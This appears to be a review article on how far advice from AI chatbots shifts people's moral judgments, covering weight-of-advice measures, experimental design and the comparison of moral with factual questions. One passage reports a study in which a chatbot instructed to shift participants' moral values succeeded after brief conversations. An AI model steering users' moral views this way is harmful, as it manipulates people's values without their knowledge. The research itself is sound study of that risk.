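# How much weight people give machine advice on moral decisions

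## Advice, its weight and the kinds of moral question

Research on machine moral advice studies whether and how an AI system's recommendation changes a person's moral judgment. Most recent work concerns chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of the methods come from older psychological research on how people use one another's advice on matters of fact.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, asked participants in the UK about someone who agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then discovers that a buyer online would pay $300. Participants indicated what the seller should do on a slider without numbers, which the researchers scored from −50 (take the $300) to +50 (keep the promise). Later in the session, they read four sentences of advice, which they believed a chatbot had just written,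 and answered again. Some read that the higher price was a "fair market opportunity" and that the uncle would probably understand. Others read that keeping the promise would strengthen the relationship and bring more joy than the money.

Suppose a participant starts at +30, reads the case for the $300, and ends at +10. The advice evidently had some effect, and on average participants did move towards whichever version they read. To say how large the effect was, we need a way to measure it and a decision about what to compare it with.

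### How often people ask

Questions of this kind are a small share of chatbot traffic, though the traffic is very large. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, ran an automatic classifier over about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. In roughly 38,000 of them, or 6%, people asked what they themselves should do. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of these. The remaining 24% was split between ethics, personal development, law, parenting and spirituality. The ethics category probably understates the moral content, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. A question about whether to tell a partner about a debt, for example, would go under relationships or finance.

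Survey evidence is rougher. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of US adults had used an LLM in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Kim (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24 about a survey by the same university centre, says 27% of respondents take personal, emotional or social questions to a chatbot. Kim describes the sample as a thousand regular AI users, so the figure may not hold for adults in general.

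The kind of help people want from a chatbot matters here as much as how often they ask. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) separated prompts that ask for a verdict ("Was my manager unfair to criticize me?") from prompts that ask for help in reaching one, such as a request for the factors that bear on whether the criticism was fair. Across two public collections of chatbot conversations, users wanted the verdict in more than 90% of requests about understanding people or judging conduct, but in under half of requests about choosing what to do. The researchers also analysed the chat histories of 52 volunteers. Among the volunteers' personal questions, the odds that a message asked the chatbot to supply the judgment, the decision or the finished wording rose by about 40% a year, but such messages stayed flat as a share of everything the volunteers typed. The volunteers already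 used chatbots for personal matters, so the trend may be steeper among them than elsewhere.

None of these figures measures the effect of the advice. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers cannot tell from a transcript whether Claude changed someone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead. To detect a change of mind, they need to know what the person thought beforehand.

### The judge–adviser design

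Psychologists get that information by asking twice. In the judge–adviser design, which goes back to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995, a participant (the "judge") gives a judgment, receives advice, and gives a final judgment. The weight of advice is the distance the judge moved, as a fraction of the distance the judge could have moved to reach the advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) ÷ (advice − initial judgment)

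Suppose a judge guesses that a jar holds 60 coins, hears that the adviser's estimate is 100, and settles on 72. The judge has moved 12 of a possible 40, which gives a weight of 0.30. A judge who stayed at 60 would score 0, and one who adopted the 100 would score 1. The formula needs the initial guess because a person who ends up close to the advice may have been close to it before hearing it.

The formula suits the coin case better than the laptop case, because the adviser in the laptop case recommends an option without giving a number. A researcher has to decide where on the slider that recommendation falls before calculating the distance that the formula divides by.

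The usual benchmark for judging whether 0.30 is a lot is 0.50, which comes from the statistics of averaging. It assumes that the judge's and the adviser's estimates are both right on average and that their errors are independent and equally large. If the judge gives the adviser's estimate a weight of w, the error variance of the final answer is [(1 − w)² + w²] times that of a single estimate. This multiple is 1 when the judge ignores the advice, 0.58 at the 0.30 of the coin example, and 0.50, its minimum, when w is 0.50. Ignoring a peer's advice therefore gives twice the minimum error variance, but moderately underweighting it adds rather little. The benchmark also depends on the quality of the adviser. If the adviser's error variance is half the judge's, the best weight is two thirds.

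People tend to give their own first judgment more weight than its accuracy warrants, which is called egocentric discounting. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky argue that this happens because judges know the reasons behind their own estimate but know much less about the adviser's, so their own seems better supported even when an outsider would rate the two equally. They also describe a distance effect, in which judges give advice less weight the further it is from what they already think. In one of their experiments, students dated 24 historical events, saw two, four or eight estimates by other students, and then revised their own, with a cash bonus for accuracy. The advice improved their estimates, but they largely disregarded the opinions furthest from their own, when they would have done better to drop those furthest from the group's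 consensus. The distance effect matters in moral studies because researchers often assign a participant advice to do the opposite of what that participant has just endorsed.

The best single estimate of how much weight people give advice comes from Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. They pooled 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets, with 17,296 participants, and found a mean weight of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). The main predictor was what participants had heard about the adviser. Advisers whose description suggested low quality received a weight of 0.32, those with a neutral description 0.37, and those who sounded expert 0.48. The difference between the lower two is uncertain. It was significant in one regression (p = 0.037), but Bailey and colleagues treat the two as equivalent in their discussion.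 Age, gender and the individualism of participants' culture did not predict the weight they gave advice, although the data included few children or older adults.

Another of their results may bear on morality. When judges knew nothing about the adviser's quality, they moved 55% of the way toward the advice on subjective or uncertain questions and 35% on questions with a definite answer. If moral questions behave like other subjective ones, people should give advice on them heavy weight. But the "subjective or uncertain" group included tasks such as rating physicians and forecasting coffee sales, which involves no moral judgment, so the result may not extend to moral questions.

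There are other reasons to treat 0.39 as only a reference point. Statistical checks suggested that studies finding low weights were missing from the literature, so the true mean may be lower. The weight also differs from one set-up to another, since almost none of the variation between results was sampling noise. And the meta-analysis covers only numerical estimates, mostly from anonymous exchanges over a computer. Bailey and colleagues searched the literature in 2020 and early 2021, before today's chatbots existed.

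### Human and algorithmic advisers

Algorithm aversion means preferring or trusting a human over an algorithm that is as good or better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion*, but the puzzle dates back to Paul Meehl's 1954 review of forecasting studies, which found that statistical formulas outperformed human judges. People nevertheless continued to prefer the human judges. Algorithm appreciation means giving an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) introduced that term in *Algorithm Appreciation*, where lay people who estimated quantities or forecast the popularity of songs followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm.

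The two findings are mostly compatible, because the participants were doing different things. In the 2015 experiments, they chose once whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus in all later rounds. In the 2019 experiments, they could take as much or as little of the advice as they liked. Someone can refuse to hand a decision over to a machine and still move a third of the way towards its estimate. The 2019 effect also weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did. A claim that people "trust" or "distrust" AI advice is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these things the researchers asked participants to do.

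### Kinds of dilemma and kinds of advice

Researchers studying moral advice must also choose which moral questions to ask. A sacrificial dilemma is a case in which harming one person would save several. The best known is the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Utilitarian advice on these dilemmas is to do whatever produces the best total outcome, which here means sacrificing the one person. Deontological advice is not to kill, because some duties and prohibitions hold even when breaking them would do more good.

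An everyday dilemma is an ordinary conflict of duties or interests, such as the laptop case. In another example from the same study, someone has agreed to attend a birthday party and is deciding whether to skip it to see a favourite band. Studies of these dilemmas usually compare altruistic advice, which favours other people's interests, with egoistic advice, which favours one's own.

Landes and colleagues chose everyday cases because few people ever have to decide whom to sacrifice, and even fewer will ask a chatbot about it. Sacrificial dilemmas clearly distinguish two moral theories, and decades of research have established how people answer them without advice. But their strangeness may affect how much weight people give advice, since someone who has kept and broken promises all their life probably has a firmer first judgment about the laptop case than about the trolley case. Wolff's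 doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg used both kinds, with deontological or utilitarian advice on nine sacrificial dilemmas and altruistic or egoistic advice on twenty everyday ones.

The two pairs of labels do not match. In the laptop case, the altruistic option is also the one that a duty to keep promises requires, so a participant who moves towards it may be responding to the uncle's interests or to the promise. The wording of the advice makes the response even harder to interpret. The altruistic text appealed to integrity and the uncle's trust, but also to self-interest, by promising the seller "a greater sense of fulfillment and joy". Participants respond to the whole text, whatever label the methods section gives it, so anyone designing such a study needs to read the advice as closely as the dilemma.

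### The missing answer key

Counting the coins in the jar shows whether the adviser was any good and whether the judge was right to revise their estimate, but the laptop question has no comparable check. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers at all. Even if they do, experimenters usually have no agreed way to establish the answer, so they can't mark the advice right or wrong. Cheng and colleagues add that the personal questions people bring to chatbots, such as whether to leave a relationship, depend on the user's own values and on circumstances that are incomplete and still changing.

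Some moral advice is plainly bad, and most people would recognise it. But when two recommendations are both defensible, there is no answer key, which makes the terms defined above hard to apply. Egocentric discounting means giving one's own view more weight than its accuracy warrants, and no one has measured either party's accuracy on a contested moral question. Algorithm aversion presupposes an algorithm at least as good as the human, and that comparison also needs an answer key. Without one, it is much harder to say whether someone relied on the advice too much or too little. Researchers can still test whether people give the same words less weight when they believe a machine wrote them.

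When there is no answer key, how a person reaches an answer matters more, and Landes and colleagues draw on a philosophical distinction between two ways of using advice. One is deference, which means adopting a recommendation because the adviser made it. A student defers, sensibly, when accepting from a physicist that matter has more than four phases. The other is weighing the reasons oneself. If a friend points out that a downhill mountain bike would be slow and uncomfortable on a flat, paved commute, the buyer can see that this is true regardless of what the friend knows about bicycles. Many philosophers who accept deference about physics object to it in morals, on the grounds that it leaves people with a conclusion and no understanding of why it holds. A participant can also do some of each, and a weight of 0.30 is compatible with any mixture of the two. Separating them requires an experiment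 that keeps the recommendation the same and changes the reasons given for it.

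## Measuring how far advice moves a moral judgment

The design of an experiment on moral advice limits which comparisons researchers can make afterwards. They have to decide whether participants answer yes or no or use a slider, whether participants answer before the advice as well as after it, whether the advice always favors the same side, and whether some participants answer twice without any advice.

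### The answer scale

Yes/no questions resemble the decisions people face, and the share of participants who changed their minds is easy to interpret. But they miss anyone who becomes less sure without changing sides. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 56 younger and 74 older adults in Japan whether it was appropriate to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate), read a counterargument written by ChatGPT, and answered again. When the researchers counted only people who crossed the middle of the scale, the difference between the age groups was not significant (p = 0.08). When they measured how far each person moved, older participants moved significantly further than younger ones (p = 0.03).

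Graded scales detect more movement, but the extra movement is harder to interpret. In the dilemma Landes and colleagues used, a person either sells a laptop to an uncle or doesn't, but participants answered on a slider. A position partway along it may mean that the participant has doubts, or is certain that the promise matters slightly more than the money. The number of points on a scale also matters, because a 6-point scale forces everyone to take a side, while a 7-point scale has a midpoint. With a midpoint, the researcher must decide whether moving to it counts as a change of mind.

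### The first judgment and the direction of the advice

Researchers can measure the effect of advice without asking for a first judgment. In Landes and colleagues' first experiment, 189 participants were randomly assigned to read either altruistic or egoistic advice before answering six everyday dilemmas once each. The egoistic group's answers were about 13 points lower on the 100-point slider. This difference is good evidence that the advice had an effect, but it doesn't show whether the altruistic advice raised answers, the egoistic advice lowered them, or both. It also can't be used to calculate any participant's weight of advice.

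The second experiment also collected a judgment before the advice, and it again assigned the direction of the advice at random. Among participants who had dealt with a helpful version of the chatbot, answers rose by about 6 points after altruistic advice and fell by about 18 after egoistic advice, a gap of 24. People may change their answers for reasons unrelated to the advice, such as boredom or second thoughts. Because the direction was random, such changes affect both groups alike and cancel out when the groups are compared.

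The 24 points probably overstate the effect on everyday dilemmas in general. AI advice had made a significant difference in only three of the six dilemmas in the first experiment, and Landes and colleagues picked the two for the second experiment, the laptop and a used car, from those three. This was a sensible way to keep the sample affordable, but it left out the dilemmas where advice had made no significant difference.

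Other studies give advice in one direction only. Landes and colleagues' third experiment used egoistic advice throughout, so a fall in the average could be drift rather than an effect of the advice. One group provides some evidence against this. Participants who read absurd reasons for the same recommendation moved about 7 points the other way, whereas a general drift would have moved all the groups in the same direction. Tamura and colleagues instead gave every participant an argument against their first answer. This avoids giving people advice they already agree with, but it makes the direction of the advice depend on that first answer.

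### A group that answers twice without advice

People often change their moral answers even when nobody has advised them. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. On average, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the 7-point scale. Few of these changes seem to result from reflection. In a third round, people who had changed their rating once were more likely to change it again, and only 16% said they had changed their mind about any dilemma because they had thought about it or discussed it.

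How often people change their answers without advice depends on the question. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people in up to ten sessions which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. When almost everyone chose the same patient, individuals gave the same answer about 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, they departed from their usual choice 10–18% of the time. Researchers who study advice deliberately choose controversial cases, where a control group matters most.

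What the control group does between its two answers also matters. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants each discussed four scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgment and four with a control agent. Their ratings changed only after the conversations meant to shift them, so neither the passage of time nor chatting itself explains the change. For written advice, a neutral summary of the dilemma could serve as the control. Some of Landes and colleagues' texts gave only a recommendation and a restatement of the case, so deleting the recommendation would have produced such a summary. However, none of their groups answered twice without advice.

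### Placing verbal advice on a slider

In Landes and colleagues' third experiment, the average answer fell 8.4 points after egoistic advice, from 25.3 to 16.9. These figures combine participants who read plausible reasons with those who read none. To turn this shift into a weight, we have to say where on the slider the advice was.

One version advised participants to "pursue the choice where you sell the laptop for more money." If that means the egoistic end of the slider, −50, the advice was 75.3 points from the average first judgment and its weight was 8.4 ÷ 75.3 = 0.11. But participants could also have taken it as a moderate preference, around −25.

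| Assumed position of the advice | Distance from the average first judgment | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 75.3 | 0.11 |
| −25 | 50.3 | 0.17 |
| −10 | 35.3 | 0.24 |

The weight more than doubles from the top row to the bottom, although the participants' answers are the same in every row. The wording of the advice doesn't show which row is right, because it only names an act, while the slider records how strongly someone favours that act. An adviser could recommend selling for more whether they thought the case was close or obvious.

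Although the advice's position on the scale is ambiguous, participants in this experiment gave it a weight below 0.39, the average in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis of numerical estimates. For the weight to reach 0.39, the advice would have to sit at about +4, on the side of keeping the promise, and no reasonable reading of the text puts it there.

A researcher who needs to calculate a weight can ask a separate group to read the advice and mark where they think the adviser stands, then use the average mark. Asking the participants instead would capture how each of them understood the advice, but their own views may influence their answers. The adviser could also mark a position on the same slider, which makes the calculation simple, but people rarely get that kind of advice from a chatbot. Whichever method researchers choose, they should also report the movement in scale points, so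 that readers can recalculate the weight with other positions for the adviser.

### The switching rate

With yes/no answers there is no distance to divide by. The natural measure is a switching rate among the people whom the advice opposes:

switching rate = share who change to the advised answer − share of the control group, with the same first answer, who make that change without advice

People who already agree with the advice are left out, since they can't switch to it. The control group has to be split by first answer because people switch without advice at different rates depending on that answer. Suppose 27 of 100 people approve of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, roughly the share that Tamura and colleagues found, and 10 of the 100 switch when asked again without advice. If the number who approve stays at 27, five people must have switched each way, which is 19% of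 those who first approved but only 7% of those who first disapproved. Subtracting 10 percentage points from both groups' switching rates would overstate the effect of advice on those who first approved and understate it on those who first disapproved.

Tamura and colleagues found that 32.31% of participants changed sides after reading a counterargument from an AI in the switch dilemma, where a lever diverts the trolley onto one person, and 36.92% did so in the footbridge dilemma. The researchers varied the order of the dilemmas, used recordings so that everyone with the same first answer read the same text, and checked that participants found the arguments about equally persuasive in both dilemmas. But they describe no group that answered again without a counterargument, so these shares may include people who would have changed sides anyway. As they point out, they also had no group that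 received the counterargument from a person, so the result can't show that an AI source made any difference.

In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 10% of participants crossed the midpoint on the footbridge case without advice. Subtracting that from the switching rate in Tamura and colleagues' study gives a rough estimate of about 27 percentage points for the effect of the counterarguments. But Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's scale had a middle option, and a further 12% moved onto or off it. If half of these people would have changed sides on a scale without a middle, the correction rises to 16 points and the estimate falls to 21. The correction may also be too large, because unprompted switching was probably rarer in Tamura and colleagues' Japanese study. An experimenter reminded participants there of their first answer, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants answered a week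 apart and saw new names in the second round. The counterarguments very likely changed some minds, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The missing control group is a bigger problem for the comparison between age groups. In the switch dilemma, 39% of older adults reversed their judgment and 23% of younger adults did. In the footbridge dilemma the figures were 41% and 32%. Tamura and colleagues suggest that older adults may use the AI's argument to spare themselves mental effort, and they note that older participants who reversed in the footbridge case had lower scores on nine of ten cognitive tests. Yet if older adults, or people with lower scores, give less stable answers anyway, they would reverse more often without hearing any argument. (The groups also differed in experience: 84% of the younger adults had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, against 12% of the older ones.)

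The same doubt applies to their finding that people who had difficulty with the judgment were more likely to reverse it, because Boerstler and colleagues found that difficult choices were less stable than easy ones even when nobody gave advice. Trust in AI and previous use of chatbots did not predict reversals, though they should have if people were deferring to the machine.

A switching rate is also a different quantity from a weight of advice. Tamura and colleagues compare their reversals of more than 30% with earlier findings that people give advice a weight of 20% to 30%, but the first figure is the share of people who reversed their judgment and the second is the share of the distance to the advice that people moved. If the advice is 6 on their 6-point scale, moving from 3 to 4 is a reversal with a weight of 0.33, while moving from 1 to 3 has a larger weight, 0.40, but is not a reversal.

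### Distortions in the data

When the advice equals a participant's first judgment, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. Participants who start close to the advice cause more trouble, because their weights are defined but can be very large. If the advice is at −50, someone who starts at −48 and ends at −44 has a weight of −2, though the movement may be due only to an unsteady hand. In a plot of weight against starting distance, these cases appear as extreme values where the distance is small. Dropping them removes people who already agreed with the advice, so the remaining sample no longer represents all participants.

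Many researchers truncate extreme weights, setting negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) does this and notes that fewer than 5% of values usually fall outside the range. Truncation may be harmless when people estimate distances between cities. In Landes and colleagues' third experiment, it would have erased the main result for the group that read absurd reasons, whose average moved away from the advice. Truncation can also create an effect from noise. If one participant moves 0.2 towards the advice by chance and another moves 0.2 away, the true average is 0 but the truncated average is 0.1. An unexpectedly large number of exact zeros is the usual sign of truncated data.

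Unsigned distances have a similar fault, because they count every movement as a response to the advice. Even without advice, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants moved their judgments by nearly one scale point on average, in one direction or the other. Tamura and colleagues' finding that older adults moved further is based on unsigned distances.

The scale cannot record a more altruistic answer from a participant who is already at +50. In the second laptop experiment, egoistic advice moved people 18 points and altruistic advice moved them 6. If they started near +25, as participants in the third experiment did, they had about 75 points of room below them and 25 above. With the advice placed at the two ends of the scale, the weights are then 0.23 for egoistic advice and 0.25 for altruistic advice. Egoistic advice therefore appears much more influential when measured in points but slightly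 less influential when measured by weight, and neither measure is simply the correct one. This problem is likely when first judgments bunch at one end of the scale, and a pilot study can find dilemmas on which they fall nearer the middle.

**Regression to the mean.** An extreme answer is partly chance, so the same person's next answer tends to be less extreme. Ratings in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's first two rounds correlated at 0.66. With that correlation and an average of 25, a participant who first answers +50 should answer about +42 the second time, even without advice. Within a single session the correlation is probably higher and the fall smaller. Regression cannot explain the fall in the average rating from 25.3 to 16.9, because everyone in that experiment received egoistic advice whatever their first answer, so upward movement by low starters offsets downward movement by high starters.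 It would be a problem if researchers analysed only the participants who began on the altruistic side. It is a problem in Tamura and colleagues' study, where every participant received an argument for the side opposite their own, so chance movement back towards the average went in the same direction as the advice. To detect regression, researchers can check whether the most extreme starters move furthest, and whether they also do so in the control group.

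Yaniv and Milyavsky described how people discount advice far from their own view. Schultze and colleagues found that people also give little weight to advice very near it. In their first experiment, 27 students estimated the distances between European capitals and saw advice that differed from their own estimates by 5% to 75%. They ignored the nearest advice about 80% of the time. As the advice got further away, the weight they gave it rose steeply and then declined slowly, while the amount they changed their estimates kept growing. The near advice still made them more confident in the estimates they kept. Someone who reads moral advice close to their own opinion may likewise give it a weight of 0 but become more confident in that opinion, which researchers will miss unless they also ask about confidence. Comparisons between two kinds of advice, or two kinds of question, are safest when the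 advice is equally far from people's initial opinions in both cases.

**Guessing what the experimenter wants.** Participants who work out the purpose of a study may change their answers to be helpful. Landes and colleagues told participants that they were rating an experimental chatbot, and hid the important dilemma among five others. In Tamura and colleagues' study, an experimenter reminded each person of their first answer and then had them read aloud an argument against it. Some may have taken this as a hint that their first answer was wrong, and the researchers explained only afterwards that neither dilemma had a correct answer. Researchers cannot tell such compliance from persuasion by the ratings alone, so they have to check for it in other ways, such as asking participants at the end what they thought the study was about.

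People who have recorded a first answer may stick to it to look consistent, which makes the advice seem weaker than it would be in ordinary use. A high share of exactly repeated answers may be a sign of this, but it could also mean that the advice didn't convince people. A better test is to skip the first question for a random half of the participants and see whether opposite advice produces a wider gap in their judgments. Landes and colleagues' first two experiments don't provide this test. The gap was wider in the second experiment, which included a first judgment, but that experiment also used a live chatbot and dilemmas on which people were easier to persuade.

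People may feel less committed to their first answer if some time passes before they give the second. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), 160 participants judged a set of dilemmas alone and returned a week later to discuss dilemmas with either a deontological or a utilitarian chatbot. A longer gap also gives people more time to change their minds on their own, but randomly assigning participants to a chatbot spreads those changes evenly across the two groups.

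### When to use a regression

Averaging individual ratios makes each point of movement count more for people who started closer to the advice. Suppose the advice is −50. One participant moves from +40 to +30, a weight of 0.11, and another moves from −45 to −50, a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.56, although together they moved only 15 of a possible 95 points, a ratio of 0.16.

If the advice is verbal and chance decides its direction, a regression avoids the division altogether:

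final judgment = a + b × first judgment + c × direction + error

Direction is +½ for altruistic advice and −½ for egoistic advice. The coefficient c is the gap between the two groups' final answers, in scale points, after adjusting for their initial answers. This method doesn't require assigning the advice a position on the slider. Participants who already agree with the advice stay in the analysis, and those who move away from it are counted as moving away. Landes and colleagues' analysis of their second experiment follows the same logic by comparing the change after each kind of advice. Adding a control group to the regression as a third condition shows how much of the gap comes from each kind of advice.

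The method works only if the direction of the advice is assigned at random. If all the advice points in one direction, there is no second group to compare. In a design like Tamura and colleagues', everyone with the same first answer receives the same advice, so the regression cannot properly separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the starting point. The method also doesn't remove the limits that the ends of the scale place on how far an answer can move.

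When the advice is a number, a regression can estimate the weight itself. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, recommend this over ratios. On a conference poster about the same work, Rebholz (2023) gives the basic equation, in which w is the weight:

final judgment = w × advice + (1 − w) × first judgment + error

The model estimates w from all the answers together and lets it vary between people and between questions. When a participant's first judgment equals the advice, the ratio is undefined, but in the model that case just adds no information about w. A first judgment very close to the advice adds little. Rebholz and colleagues reanalysed earlier data on algorithm appreciation and again found that lay people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's, so that result does not depend on averaging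 ratios.

Simple ratios are adequate when the advice is numerical and the experimenter has set it far from every first judgment. For most moral advice, c is the safer estimate, but it is measured in points on a particular slider, so a researcher can't directly compare it with a weight from an experiment about coins in a jar.

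## Comparing moral questions with factual ones

No published experiment appears to have compared how much weight the same people give AI advice on moral and factual questions under matched conditions. The closest experiments suggest that AI advice influences people less when a question has no checkable answer. This seems to hold for human advice too, so distrust of machines can't be the whole explanation.

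### Reasons to expect more weight, or less

People tend to take more advice when they are unsure, and a moral dilemma can leave them unsure with no way to check their answer. Advice may also relieve the discomfort of facing a dilemma. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that adding reasons did not make people more likely to follow moral advice, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or from a moral adviser. They concluded that advice offers "a cheap way to escape from a moral dilemma". Guessing the number of coins in a jar causes no such discomfort, so on this account people should give moral advice more weight than factual advice.

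Conviction could have the opposite effect, because someone who is sure that promises are binding may dismiss contrary advice as a mistake and see no reason to change their answer. The case for averaging is also weaker for moral questions, because two people's errors can cancel out only if there is a right answer. Someone who thinks the laptop question has no right answer has no statistical reason to move toward the advice.

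These arguments apply whoever gives the advice. Doubt that machines understand morality applies only to AI, and research from 2018 and 2019 gave reason to expect that it matters. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, cite Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018) for the idea that such aversion comes from a belief that machines lack agency and can't make compassionate or morally sound decisions. Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trusted and relied on algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, and that making a task seem more objective could raise trust. Logg, Minson and Moore had found algorithm appreciation in estimates and forecasts. Together, these results suggested that people would welcome a machine's help with numbers but resist it on moral questions.

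Much of the evidence for resistance concerns whether people would consult a machine or give it a moral job, rather than how much weight they give its advice. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), participants rated their willingness to consider asking a chatbot for moral advice at 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. In one experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), with 302 participants, the average preference for AI was 34 for making moral decisions and 47 for checking that others complied with moral rules. An adviser does neither job, and someone who would never ask a machine for advice may still change their judgment after reading its recommendation.

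### What a fair test needs

People differ widely in how much advice they take, so a fair test would give the same people both kinds of question and use the same scale for both. In the laptop case, participants could use a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how strongly the seller ought to keep the promise and to estimate what percentage of people say they would keep it. A survey could establish the actual percentage. The experimenter could then place the advice a fixed distance, say 25 points, from each person's first answer to either question. This would control for the distance effect and give the moral advice a definite position on the scale.

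Difficulty is harder to match between moral and factual questions. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, confirmed that their hard questions were hard by showing that participants answered them less accurately, less confidently and more slowly. Moral answers can't be scored for accuracy, but researchers can still compare confidence and response times, and check how often people change their answers without advice. They should ask about confidence after each first judgment and before the advice appears, because the advice may change it. They should also withhold the correct answers to the factual questions until the end, since participants can't get such feedback on the moral ones.

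The human and AI advisers also have to be comparable. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared six people on a live video call with a single synthetic voice, using only moral dilemmas. When the voice gave reasons, it influenced participants almost as much as the group did. But the group and the voice also differed in number and social presence, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of advice coming from a human or a machine.

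The comparison needs both human and AI advisers because it is ambiguous by itself if people give AI advice less weight on moral questions. The weights in this table are invented.

| Adviser | Factual question | Moral question | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| AI, if people doubt its advice no more on morals | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| AI, if people doubt its advice more on morals | 0.45 | 0.20 | −0.25 |

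A researcher who tested only the AI would see a fall of 0.25 (bottom row) and might attribute all of it to distrust of machines. But there is also a fall of 0.15 with a human adviser (top row), so only the remaining 0.10 is specific to AI. This difference is called the interaction of domain and adviser. Averaging over the two domains would hide it, because both advisers average 0.325.

When the advice is a number, the regression for estimating weights extends naturally to this design:

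final judgment − first judgment = (w₀ + w₁ × moral + w₂ × AI + w₃ × moral × AI) × (advice − first judgment) + error

Here "moral" is 1 for a moral question and 0 for a factual one, and "AI" is 1 for an AI adviser and 0 for a human. The top and bottom rows of the table correspond to w₀ = 0.40, w₁ = −0.15, w₂ = 0.05 and w₃ = −0.10. A negative interaction, w₃, means that the weight people give to advice falls more for the AI than for the human when the question is moral rather than factual.

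### Judging the age and trustworthiness of faces

Phillips, Weidemann and colleagues (2025) provide the best-matched comparison of questions with and without a right answer, in *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*. They showed 177 adults in Australia the same 24 faces in two blocks. Participants estimated each person's age in one block and rated how trustworthy the person looked, from 0 to 100, in the other. After each answer, they saw a number described only as "the advice" and could revise their answer. The number was the average answer of people in an earlier study (154 for age and 199 for trustworthiness), but participants were not told where it came from. Participants gave the advice a mean weight of 0.54 on age and 0.39 on trustworthiness.

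Phillips and colleagues had predicted the reverse. Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis had found that people gave advice more weight on subjective or uncertain questions, but it mostly compared separate studies that differed in many other ways. Here each person answered both questions about the same faces. An earlier experiment by Van Swol also gave both kinds of task to one sample, and it too found that people took more advice on maths problems than on film ratings.

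Difficulty doesn't explain the result. Participants found trustworthiness harder to judge than age, and within each task those who found it harder gave the advice more weight, so difficulty should have led them to give more weight to advice about trustworthiness. Participants were also more confident about trustworthiness, which might explain the result, but their confidence didn't correlate with the weight they gave advice on either task. They rated difficulty and confidence at the end of the experiment, after seeing all the advice. Phillips and colleagues suggest that motives differed: people want to be accurate when they estimate an age, but a trustworthiness rating has no correct answer for them to aim for.

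The advice itself may also have differed in how useful it seemed. On the 100-point trustworthiness scale, it averaged about 46 for the less trustworthy faces and 59 for the more trustworthy ones, so participants mostly saw numbers near the middle of the scale. The ages in the photographs ranged far more widely. The trustworthiness advice was also slightly further from people's first answers, at a distance of 13.0% of the scale compared with 10.8% for age. Phillips and colleagues treat this distance as a measure of actual difficulty, but it shows only disagreement when there is no correct answer. The weight formula also divides by this distance, but the gap between 13.0% and 10.8% looks too small to account for much of the difference between 0.54 and 0.39.

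A rating of trustworthiness is a subjective impression of a stranger's character from a photograph. Unlike a moral dilemma, it involves no conflict of duties and no decision. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the lack of a right answer doesn't by itself make people rely on advice, but it can't show how moral conviction affects their use of it. Because the advice had no named source, the experiment also can't show whether the weight people gave it would have fallen more for an AI adviser than for a human one.

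The data can help plan an experiment to test whether the adviser's effect differs between moral and factual questions. The reported averages, spreads and test statistic imply that participants' weights on the two tasks correlated at about 0.6. If weights on moral and factual questions correlated as strongly, and everyone answered both kinds, detecting an interaction of 0.10 with 80% power would take about 110 people per adviser. With a separate group for each of the four combinations of adviser and question type, it would take over 1,100 people in total. Either design would need more people if it used only a few dilemmas, because each weight would average over fewer answers than the 24 that Phillips and colleagues used.

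### Experiments with both AI and human advisers

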